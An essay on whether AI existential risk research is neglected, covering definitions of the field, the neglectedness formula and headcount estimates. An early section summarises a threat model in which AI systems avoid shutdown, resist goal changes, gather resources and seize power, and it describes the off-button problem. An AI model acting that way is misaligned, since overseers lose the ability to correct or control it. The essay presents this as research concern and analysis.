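# Are AI existential risk researchers neglected? Their numbers, their resources and their account of their own standing

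## The disagreement and its terms

AI existential risk researchers study whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and how people might prevent either outcome. They often say that there are too few of them and that others do not take them seriously. Some of their critics say that a surprising number of people already work on this one hypothetical danger, and that they draw money and attention away from harms that are happening now.

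80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its introduction to the subject, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, says that there "aren't nearly enough people" working on the challenges of advanced AI. Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, likewise says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that if AI could match human abilities at any time in the next thirty years, "we should have a lot of people working on this". The complaint about how these researchers are regarded is more personal. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who works on AI safety, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that when he first raised the danger with other AI researchers, as a master's student, virtually all of them mocked him or called him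 crazy.

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the critics, granted in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that serious AI risk researchers are a tiny part of the world. But he said that the people preoccupied with AI risk are a huge part of everyone willing to think seriously about the future.

Both sides could be right. A group can be small compared with climate science and large compared with the study of other distant dangers, and its size does not determine what people think of it. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "researcher" and "neglected" to mean different things.

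### What the researchers worry about

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. The definition includes a future in which everyone survives but nobody can ever again overrule AI systems, and it excludes a disaster that kills millions of people but leaves the rest able to rebuild.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a common argument for the risk in five claims. First, people will probably build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, because a system that could plan and finish weeks of work on its own would be worth a lot of money. Second, developers do not know how to set such goals reliably, and a system with almost any long-term goal has reasons to avoid shutdown, resist changes to the goal and gather money and computing power. It may also have a reason to take power from people,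 since they might interfere. Third, sufficiently capable systems could succeed in taking power, perhaps by working together as a huge number of copies. Fourth, companies might still build them without enough safeguards. Fifth, work on the problem is neglected and can make progress.

The last claim, that the field is neglected, is about the field rather than the danger, so a reader could accept all the others and still conclude that enough people already work on the problem. Neglect is both a complaint of people in the field and a premise in the argument for joining it, which is one reason to check the claim carefully.

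80,000 Hours also includes a route to catastrophe that doesn't need an AI with goals of its own, in which a dangerous group uses AI to gain and keep unprecedented power over everybody else. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the worry about AI catastrophe from the speculations of twentieth-century mathematicians, through a handful of institutes and online communities in the 2000s, to the growth of research and funding that followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

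### Who belongs to the field

An AI existential risk researcher is someone whose main work is to understand or reduce existential risk from AI, through technical or policy research. AI safety is the wider field of making AI systems reliable and controllable. Work on existential risk is part of that field, though people disagree about how large a part.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. On what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, including bias and breaches of privacy as well as extinction. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad conception, and they observe that many people in the field profess it but talk and act as if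 the narrow one were true. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also defines AI safety broadly, from immediate failures to existential dangers. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger used a separate, narrower term, "existential safety", and deliberately set aside other safety problems and social issues.

Three imaginary people show what hangs on the choice.

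A full-time theorist at a non-profit who works on the shutdown problem counts as an AI existential risk researcher, because her main work is on existential risk. In Burden's description of the problem, designers give an AI system an off-button and must decide how much value the system places on being shut down. If they set the value too low, the system will resist. If they set it too high, the system has a reason to behave so badly that people press the button. If they try to make it indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the results fall short of the best. No setting produces a machine that simply lets people correct it. Some writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in machines and reduces them. Their account would exclude the theorist because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, abstract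 arguments about the goals of future AI do not use an engineer's methods.

The second person is an engineer at an AI company who trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. People compare the chatbot's answers, and the training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. This is AI safety on the broad conception. It is harder to say whether it is work on existential risk, because "harmful requests" covers both demands for hate speech and demands for instructions to make a dangerous chemical, and the engineer may deal with both. The answer also depends on her purpose, since she may see the job as improving the product or as practice for controlling much stronger systems later. Two engineers writing much the same code could therefore be classified differently, and an outsider could not tell them apart from a staff list.

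A professor who works on robustness might study why an image classifier that does well in the laboratory fails when pictures are noisy or an attacker has altered them slightly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, would count him as an AI safety researcher. They searched mainly peer-reviewed literature for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and kept those whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI. The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also warn that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude people like him, who care about safe systems but do not accept the predictions of catastrophe.

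The professor is outside the field by the test of main work, but he can still contribute to it, as a statistician does to medicine. Existential risk researchers may well use his results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical agenda from 2016, lists robustness to changed conditions among its five problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit that agenda with turning philosophers' concerns about existential risk into a programme for engineers.

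Counts also depend on where one looks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the online forums where much discussion of existential risk takes place, and Roytburg and Miller, who studied conference papers, left out preprints. Either search would easily find a professor who publishes in the usual academic venues but could miss a theorist who doesn't. Critch and Krueger remarked in 2020 that much of the thinking on existential risk from AI was still informal or non-technical. A count based on published AI safety papers can therefore leave out some people who think mostly about extinction and include others who never think about it.

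Harding and Kirk-Giannini stress that the border of a discipline influences who counts as an expert, who gets a hearing in politics and how funders set priorities. Including the professor makes the field larger and adds a member whose topic other computer scientists find perfectly normal. A wider border therefore weakens both the claim that the researchers are few and the claim that they lack respect. People on either side have a motive to choose the border that suits their argument, or to use the wide one when counting money and the narrow one when counting people.

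Counting people by their main work seems right here, since the researchers' complaint is about existential risk and not about reliable software in general. But this test doesn't settle whether to count the engineer, and companies employ many people with jobs like hers, so any estimate of the field's size should be a range.

### Three senses of "neglected"

80,000 Hours says that far fewer people work on the most important challenges from AI than on problems such as climate change, and far fewer than the scale of the coming changes warrants. These two claims need different evidence.

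In one sense, a neglected field is one with few resources, meaning people, money and time. Anyone can check this by counting, once there is agreement on what belongs to the field and what to compare it with. Effective altruists have made this sense precise with a formula that defines neglectedness as the percentage by which one more person or dollar raises the total.

Whether a field has fewer resources than its problem deserves depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how much humanity would lose, and whether work done now would help. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) makes Krueger's view clear in its title, and on that view the right number of researchers is very large. Hanson, in 2019, thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He wanted some people working on the question at all times, if only to judge whether the time for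 serious work had come, but he thought most of the effort should wait until the problems became concrete. He and Krueger could agree on the exact number of researchers and still disagree about whether the field was neglected, because they disagree about AI itself.

Standing, the third matter, is how colleagues, institutions and the public regard the researchers, as distinct from how many there are and what resources they have. Krueger writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that by about 2016 other researchers had mostly stopped mocking him. They would listen, call his work "cool" and change the subject, as one might with a member of a cult. A person's general reputation does not always carry over to the topic. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the main AI textbook, began to speak publicly about the danger in 2013, and Krueger recalls that people in his part of the field dismissed Russell as a man of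 the old, pre-machine-learning school. Outside the universities, *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes a White House press secretary who could not suppress her laughter when asked whether AI might kill everyone. These are the accounts of one man with a cause to advance, but they show what the researchers mean by not being taken seriously.

A group can be neglected in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose an island has an old volcano and three volcanologists, and spends much less on them than on its harbour. If the volcano has been dead for a million years, three may be enough. They have few resources but no good reason to ask for more, and their standing is excellent, since the island's other scientists admire them and the governor takes their calls. Now suppose the volcano starts to smoke, and a rich eccentric pays for thirty more volcanologists, whose methods the other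 scientists find embarrassing. The group is now large, but it may still be too small for the danger, and it has lost its standing among other scientists.

In practice, standing and resources affect each other. Hanson told AI Impacts that academics neglect many topics because they cannot impress anyone with them, and if he is right, low standing will keep a field small even when the subject matters. But a field can be small and poorly regarded by other academics and still influence policy. Obsolete describes the people who warn of existential risk as a "small but influential community", and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) as attributing outsized influence over policy to a relatively small group.

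### The groups in the dispute

Effective altruists supplied much of the field's early money and staff. Machine-learning academics develop the methods behind modern AI, and they are the colleagues whose respect Krueger felt he lacked. AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, mostly from AI systems already in use. Safety staff at AI companies work on the systems their employers build and sell. Some people belong to more than one of these groups. Krueger, for example, is both a machine-learning academic and an existential risk researcher.

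AI ethics researchers have a particular stake in whether existential risk research is called "neglected". According to Roytburg and Miller, AI ethics and AI safety researchers both warn that too little is invested in making AI harmless, but they disagree about what that would involve and mostly write papers within their own group. Critics of work on existential risk say it diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that people already suffer, and that fall hardest on marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Critics can make it without believing that existential risk researchers are numerous by ordinary standards, as long as those researchers take a large share of the limited resources available.

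## How neglectedness is calculated, and where the calculation fails

Holden Karnofsky developed the framework behind the word "neglected" around 2013, while looking for causes worth funding at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces his thinking through several blog posts from 2013 and 2014. Karnofsky wanted causes that were important, tractable (meaning that extra work would make progress) and uncrowded. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned these three criteria into quantities that can be multiplied together. 80,000 Hours adopted his version and calls the quantities scale, solvability and neglectedness.

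| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Solvability | share of the problem solved ÷ percentage growth in resources |
| Neglectedness | percentage growth in resources ÷ added person or dollar |

Multiplying the three factors cancels the share of the problem solved, which appears in the first and second, and the percentage growth in resources, which appears in the second and third. The result is the good done per added person or dollar, which is what a donor or job-seeker wants to know.

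Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and 50 researchers study it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 100 lives a year, which is its scale. Suppose also that a 1% increase in researchers would solve 0.2% of the problem, which is its solvability. One more researcher is a 2% increase, which is its neglectedness. The extra researcher would therefore save 100 × 0.2 × 2 = 40 lives a year. If 500 people already studied the disease, and its scale and solvability were the same, the extra researcher would save four.

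Numbers like these are unavailable for most problems, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses rough scores instead. A difference of two points represents a tenfold difference, and users add the scores rather than multiplying the factors.

| Neglectedness score | Direct spending per year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
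| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

If money and staff give different scores, the user takes the lower one. In every row of the table, one full-time worker corresponds to $100,000, so a field with high salaries or large computing bills will look more crowded by its budget than by its headcount. 80,000 Hours also assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem, unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. The scores are easy to get wrong, and the organisation's own illustration gives a problem with $10 billion a year a 4 when its table gives a 2, which is a tenfold error.

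### Why the next person counts for less

Measuring added resources as a percentage makes sense only if equal percentage increases do roughly equal good. 80,000 Hours thinks they usually do. Returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, and it considers a logarithmic curve the most likely shape. On such a curve, every doubling of resources brings the same progress, so going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

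The rest follows in two lines. Let R be the number of people already at work and k a constant that depends on the problem, and write the progress they make as

G(R) = k ln R.

One more person then adds

k ln(R + 1) − k ln R = k ln(1 + 1/R) ≈ k/R,

because ln(1 + x) is very close to x when x is small. The value of one more person is therefore proportional to 1/R. In the language of the three factors, solvability stays the same as the field grows, since a 1% increase always buys the same progress, and the whole decline shows up in neglectedness.

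One argument for a logarithmic curve, rather than some other curve that flattens out, starts from ignorance. Suppose nobody knows how many years of one person's work a problem will take, and each tenfold range seems equally likely to contain the answer. Then going from 10 years of work to 100 adds the same chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes a hundred times as much work. Cotton-Barratt modelled many opportunities whose costs and benefits varied independently and, according to the 2024 essay *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, also found that returns were approximately logarithmic under reasonable assumptions.

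The curve can't be right everywhere. It falls to minus infinity as R approaches zero and rises without limit as R grows, though no number of people can solve more than the whole problem. It is an approximation for fields that already exist and are far from finished.

### From 400 people to 1,100

Published estimates of the number of people working on existential risk from AI have risen from about 400 to about 1,100. One more person increases a field of 400 by 0.25% and a field of 1,100 by 0.09%. If returns are logarithmic, a person joining the larger field adds about 36% as much value as one joining the smaller field.

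A researcher who joins a field of 1,100 people could still be as valuable as one who joined when it had 400 if something else had risen by a factor of 2.75 (1,100 divided by 400). That could be the stakes (how likely the catastrophe is and how much humanity would lose), the chance that work on the problem succeeds, or both, in which case an increase of about two-thirds in each would be enough. People who were already very worried have less room to raise their estimate of the risk. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% when the field had 400 people could now put it at 27.5% and consider the two researchers equally valuable. For someone who put it at 40%, the same increase would give an impossible 110%, so they would have to argue that researchers have become more likely to succeed.

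The field has still gained overall. On the same curve, the 700 newcomers together add about as much as the 255 people needed to grow the field from 145 to 400.

The 36% figure assumes logarithmic returns, which are the case η = 1 in a more general family of curves where the value of one more person is proportional to 1/R^η. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but that in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, the charity evaluator. With that value, the recruit to the larger field would be worth 68% as much as the earlier one, and stakes 1.46 times as high would make up the difference. With an η of 2, she would be worth 13% as much. GiveWell's figure comes from grants to charities and is not a basis for estimating returns to AI research, but it shows that 36% is what one plausible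 curve implies, not a measurement.

The drop is also small compared with the errors in the method. Interpolating between rows of the scoring table gives a score of about 6.8 for 400 people and about 5.9 for 1,100. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems' total scores differ by four points or more, and treats a difference of three or less as a close call. So the growth of the field could change the result of a close comparison between AI risk and another problem, but not a clear one.

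### When more people make the next one more useful

The formula breaks down for a problem that nobody works on, because the first person is an infinite percentage increase. This does not matter for a field of 400, but small fields have a related difficulty, which *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) describes from experience in animal welfare. Saulius had found causes that apparently nobody was working on, such as the treatment of fish sold as bait and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first counted this as an advantage, before realising how hard it is to start work on them. A newcomer to such a cause has no experts to learn from and no organisation to join, and must persuade people to care about something they have never heard of.

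In an interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill concluded that returns generally follow an S-shaped curve. At first, each new person adds more than the one before, because people are still working out what to do. Later, returns diminish. If nobody had ever discussed or invested in AI, to take his example, people who suddenly noticed it would not know where to begin. He counted the groundwork already laid as a reason to keep working on AI rather than move to a problem such as war between great powers, which he thought might matter just as much.

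80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at a very small scale, but thinks this is more common inside a single organisation than across a whole problem. A field with several institutes and two decades of writing has probably done most of its set-up work. A commenter on the essay by saulius argued in 2021 that AI research was still at the far left of the curve, where returns increase, because nobody was yet building anything that resembled dangerous AI. That argument is weaker now that researchers have much more capable systems to experiment on. These systems may also have made each researcher more productive, which would explain part of the missing factor of 2.75.

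The same commenter, who writes under the name Arepo, had made a deeper objection in *Against neglectedness* (2017). Work on some problems achieves almost nothing until it is finished. Eradicating an infectious disease is one example, and making AI safe is another if any flaw in its design could still lead to disaster. If such a job takes 5,000 years of work, the first year is exactly as necessary as the last, so diminishing returns do not apply.

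That would be correct if somebody knew the total, but nobody does. A reader replying to *Concave and convex altruism*, a 2022 essay on increasing and diminishing returns, pointed out that uncertainty about how much work is needed brings diminishing returns back. An extra year of work matters only if it completes the job. If the total is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, the chance that it is exactly R years is proportional to 1/R. An all-or-nothing problem of unknown size therefore leads to the same formula as a problem that people solve bit by bit.

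The formula fits politics less well. A bill with 49% of the votes fails, so the supporters who give it a majority achieve more than those who came before. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) uses the abolition of slavery to argue for joining well-known causes. Abolition was widely known, and it succeeded through mass mobilisation and alliances, such as the one between Quakers and evangelical Christians. A campaign can also recruit people who will recruit others. The field employs both theorists and lobbyists, and the 1/R rule is a better guide to the value of adding a theorist than a lobbyist.

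Defenders of the framework have a technical answer to all these cases. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) shows that the three factors are an instance of the chain rule in calculus, which holds for a returns curve of any shape, including one with set-up costs. This defends the definition, but getting from a headcount to a figure like 36% also requires assuming that solvability stays constant, which the chain rule does not justify. According to the EA Forum's summary, MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed in 2022 to replace neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how existing work raises or lowers the value of additional work.

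### Why has nobody else come?

A problem may have a small budget because donors have overlooked it, or because they have considered it and found better uses for their money. If all donors shared the same values and information, they would move money from worse opportunities to better ones until the last dollar did equal good everywhere. Another dollar would then do no more good for a problem with a small budget than for one with a large budget, and a problem would have no budget only if even the first dollar did too little good. Real donors disagree more and know less, but to the extent that they are informed, a low budget is some evidence that more money would do little good.

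80,000 Hours advises people to treat neglect as a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. It gives ageing as a cautionary example. Only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent the causes of physical ageing, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. A bad reason would be that other people do not value what is at stake. The organisation argues that someone who cares about an issue ten times as much as the average person should expect ten times the impact, by their own values, from working on it, and it thinks that society greatly undervalues future generations.

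If Krueger is right, the field stayed at 400 people because other AI researchers found the subject embarrassing, and the neglect was an opportunity. Hanson's view that most of the work should wait until the problems became concrete would make the small number a sensible response to the evidence. The headcount is the same in both cases, and the formula has no separate term for the reason, which can affect the result only through the estimates of scale and solvability. Anyone who gives every problem about the same solvability will let neglectedness decide the ranking and will tend to favour hopeless causes.

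People who say AI risk is no longer neglected tend to overlook that, just as an empty field is a warning, a growing one is mildly encouraging. When well-informed people choose to join, that is some evidence that the problem is more serious or more tractable than outsiders thought. This evidence partly offsets the fall in the value of the next recruit, and it offsets more if people joined because of arguments and results than if they joined because there were jobs.

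### Whom to count, and when

80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, and a motivated person could make almost any problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. At the absurd extreme, an advocate could define one poor person who receives no aid as a separate problem and call it infinitely neglected, even if helping her costs exactly as much as helping any other poor person.

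The reply is to measure scale and neglectedness for the same problem. Defining the problem narrowly then reduces its scale as well as the resources counted, so it gives no advantage unless the narrow problem really is a better opportunity. 80,000 Hours makes a similar adjustment for indirect work, such as that of the many biologists who contribute to the study of ageing without meaning to. It normally leaves such people out of the headcount and lowers the solvability score instead, since doubling a small number of specialists achieves little when most of the progress comes from elsewhere. Including the biologists should give about the same final answer, as long as the solvability estimate changes to match.

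The calculation is harder to apply to a growing field. Take the engineers at AI companies whose work may or may not be about existential risk, and suppose, for illustration, that their number stays at 4,000. The field then grows from 4,400 to 5,100, and the value of one more person falls only to 86% of what it was. If their number instead rises from 1,000 to 5,000 over the same period, the field grows from 1,400 to 6,100, and the value falls to 23%. A careful person could adjust solvability each time and get consistent results, but someone who only wants to know whether the field is still neglected will probably quote whichever percentage is at hand.

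The formula also counts only the people working today, so it leaves out future growth. A student who enters a field of 1,100 may need five years to become useful. If the field has grown by another factor of 2.75 by then, she will be one of about 3,000, and will add 0.03% to its workforce instead of 0.09%. Donny Feng points out that people often assume a problem that gets no attention now will not get much later, so nobody else would have done their work. That assumption is reasonable for the welfare of rodents fed to pet snakes, but much weaker for a danger that gets easier to see as the technology improves.

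80,000 Hours admits that it has no general solution, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as their present level. Growth is not always a reason to stay out of a field, because early arrivals may influence what later ones work on. In the same interview about AI, MacAskill thought that vast increases in investment made it exactly the right time to concentrate on the subject. His argument is a reason to join early in that growth, and it weakens with each year someone waits.

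### Is the factor needed at all?

*Against neglectedness* also objects to the cancellation itself. If the middle terms cancel, their values don't affect the answer, and multiplying and dividing by any unrelated nonzero number would work just as well. Expanding the fraction this way doesn't help anyone estimate how much good an extra person or dollar would do, and anyone who can already estimate that doesn't need to know how many people are working on the problem.

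Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, concedes that the three factors multiply to give expected value under idealised definitions, but says people probably don't use them that way. He separates three meanings of "neglected". A cause may be neglected because extra resources would fund more promising work, because one cares about it far more than society does, or because few people and dollars go to it. Oesterheld argues that only the first matters in itself, and that people mostly measure the other two because they are easier to measure. To estimate the value of the next person from a headcount, they also need the returns curve, whose shape and scale differ from problem to problem.

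The long form is still useful when the short question is too hard to answer. 80,000 Hours recommends estimating cost-effectiveness directly where the data exist, as they do for many health programmes. No such data exist for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Hardly anyone can say how much $1,000 of AI safety research reduces the risk of extinction. People can at least count researchers and then guess what twice as many would achieve, and others can see and dispute that guess. The danger is that people start to use the count as a substitute for estimating what more researchers would achieve.

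Direct estimates can also account for who the extra person is. *Against neglectedness* argues that a small number of people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so we should compare pairings of people and causes rather than causes alone. In a comment below the essay, 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit, which can make a hundredfold difference. If so, the growth from 400 to 1,100 matters little to any individual choosing a career. Someone twice as well suited to AI risk as to their next-best option would already make up most of the loss from that growth.

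The same reply suggested combining people and money by taking the square root of their product, so that a large increase in money without new staff would make each extra person more valuable. But if returns are logarithmic, money has no effect on the value of one more person, which still falls in inverse proportion to the number of people. This is because the logarithm of that square root is half the logarithm of the money plus half the logarithm of the people. More money would make each extra person more valuable only if returns diminished more slowly than logarithmically.

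### What the formula cannot measure

The calculation does not include researchers' standing. Each researcher adds one to R, whether her colleagues admire her or think she belongs to a cult. Contempt might reduce the headcount by keeping recruits away, or reduce solvability by making it harder to get results accepted. But the field could grow from 400 people to 1,100, or to 100,000, and its members could still truthfully complain that nobody respects them.

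The formula also does not determine how much effort a problem deserves. It compares the value of adding one more person to different problems, so a result for one problem means little without a result for another. *Everything is neglected* dismisses claims that a cause receives less than it should, because in an ideal world nearly every cause would receive more. The essay is nearly as critical of comparisons between causes, since an advocate can always find something that receives more money. Most good causes look underfunded next to the $15 billion a year that Americans spend on ice cream. The essay recommends that donors compare only the options they are actually choosing between. That is sensible advice for donors, but it does not settle whether too few people work on existential risk from AI.

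Suppose returns are logarithmic and we want to divide a fixed number of people among several problems so as to do the most good. The last person added to each problem should be equally valuable, so k/R must be the same for every problem, and each problem should get people in proportion to its k. A field is then too small if its share of the people is smaller than its share of the total k. But k combines scale and solvability, and Krueger would put it far higher for AI risk than Hanson would have in 2019.

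## How many people work on existential risk from AI

The figures of 400 and 1,100 come from Stephen McAleese, who estimated the size of the field in 2022 and again in September 2025. No register of AI existential risk researchers exists, so he listed the organisations that employ them, estimated how many people at each do relevant work, and added these up. His results are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half the week count as one.

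### How McAleese counted

In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which left out the safety of self-driving cars and research on biased algorithms. He counted anyone who did such work as a researcher, including engineers and policy analysts. He most trusted web pages that listed an organisation's researchers, but he also asked people who worked there, collected authors' names from publications and looked at LinkedIn's staff figures. He then added about 80 people, including independent researchers, academics and trainees, by going through everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of how to give AI systems the goals that people intend. The total was about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, which covers policy, strategy and advocacy.

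Several other estimates from 2022 put the number of technical researchers between 100 and 200, so McAleese's estimate was high for its time. One reader wanted to cut his non-technical figure, then 93, to about 55, because several think tanks on the list employed few people who worked on AI safety. McAleese lowered some of his estimates and removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers.

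For the 2025 count, he searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and made what he called "an intuitive guess". At large companies, he tried to count only the teams that worked full-time on safety or on how models work internally. He estimated 620 technical FTEs at organisations that were still active and 489 non-technical FTEs, which he rounded to 600 and 500. Later corrections changed these totals by only a few per cent.

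| Largest technical employers | FTEs | Largest non-technical employers | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 |
| Apart Research | 40 | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| METR | 31 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Epoch AI | 20 |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Pause AI and Epoch AI have 20 people each. The figure for Apart Research is doubtful because McAleese mistakenly listed it twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The UK AI Security Institute is the largest employer across both lists, with 75 people. It is a government body that did not exist at the time of the first count.

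### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted a curve to his technical data and found that the number of organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of staff by 21%. For non-technical work, he estimated both rates at about 30%. His totals imply that staff numbers grew faster than this. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year, and non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. The whole field grew by about 40% a year.

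The fitted curve is too flat because McAleese assumed for simplicity that each organisation had always had as many safety staff as it has now, which inflates the early years. Google DeepMind, for example, is given 30 in 2010, the year it was founded. Someone who knew the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, whereas the curve showed about 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His 2022 model, which assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, had put staff growth at 28%.

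The two totals are also hard to compare. The 2025 list is longer partly because it includes organisations he had missed before, so some of the people added were already working in the field. But the earlier count included 80 people he found through the Alignment Forum, and the 2025 count has no equivalent group, which makes the increase look smaller than it was.

Founding dates give firmer evidence of growth. About 440 of the 1,100 people work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Some of them will have moved from older organisations, but it is unlikely that all did, because the older organisations on the list together still have more staff than the whole field had in the 2022 count. The number of researchers who label their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance" also rose from 45 to over 300.

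### Missing people, and people who don't belong

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people who work at AI safety organisations. The researcher said this left out plenty of academics who work on AI safety elsewhere, and that the count also missed many Chinese groups, some of which have "AI safety" in their names. McAleese accepted the point about academics, and gave the example of someone who studies language models and splits her time between safety and other work. His count would not include her. Another reader thought that dozens of organisations doing at least some AI safety work were missing, and named several. McAleese replied that he had never come across them in his search and would work on adding them.

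The estimate also overcounts in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese put at 25 FTEs, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, because it covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics. He expected the same of other broad groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The list also includes the AI Now Institute, which is better known for its work on corporate power and present-day harms and belongs with AI ethics. Counting only a quarter of the staff at these three organisations would remove about 40 people from the total.

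The counts for the Berkeley centre show how rough all these figures are. An earlier count by another author put the number of people there at 41, when its entire staff, including visitors and assistants, was 24. McAleese put it at 10. The researcher who worked there said the right number was about 18.

One commenter tried to estimate how many people were still missing after noticing that McAleese's later count had raised his figures for earlier years, which suggested that the earlier counts had missed people. If the pattern continued, the true number of technical researchers would be 50% to 100% higher than the published one, or between 930 and 1,240. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from assuming constant staff numbers, which raises the early figures even if nobody was missing. The commenter's range is therefore probably too high, but the true number is still likely to be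 above the published one, because the omissions readers found seem to outnumber the 40 or so people who don't belong in the count.

### Safety staff at AI companies

Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a 2026 count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to say how many people they employed on safety, so a columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to find out. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also found low shares, from under 5% of staff at one large AI company to under 1% at another.

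McAleese's two lists together included only 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI. At Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people and McAleese found 40. Much of the difference comes from whom each counted. Glass.ai included people who keep systems secure or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests would easily qualify for Glass.ai's count.

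The companies that replied said that even this figure was too low, but none offered another. Anthropic told Mint that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. That may be true, but a company also has reason to say so if it wants to look careful. Outsiders cannot check the claim without staff lists, which the companies refuse to publish.

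Replacing McAleese's 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 1,100 to about 1,370. Company staff with identifiable safety jobs therefore account for only a small part of the gap between his total and "a few thousand".

### From 1,100 to a few thousand

80,000 Hours cites McAleese's total but thinks it may be too low, because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. McAleese did include several university research groups and general technology-policy institutes, but the criticism of his coverage is fair. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major risks from AI. It gives no breakdown and says that not all of them concentrate on AI systems that seek power. Its list of major risks also includes easier access to biological weapons and conflict between great powers, so its count could include a specialist in preventing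 engineered pandemics whom McAleese's leaves out.

Support staff could account for much of the rest. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, had earlier estimated for 80,000 Hours that 400 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. He thought another 800 worked in complementary roles, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. If the 1,100 were all direct workers and the same two-to-one ratio held, the field would have 3,300 people. But McAleese took many of his figures from team pages, which often list managers and administrators, so applying the ratio to his total would count some people twice.

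Counting trainees could also change the total a great deal. Hilton left out people still building up their skills. According to one forecast, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone, about twice the whole workforce that McAleese found in 2025. If each fellowship lasted three months, the fellows would add between 500 and 625 FTEs.

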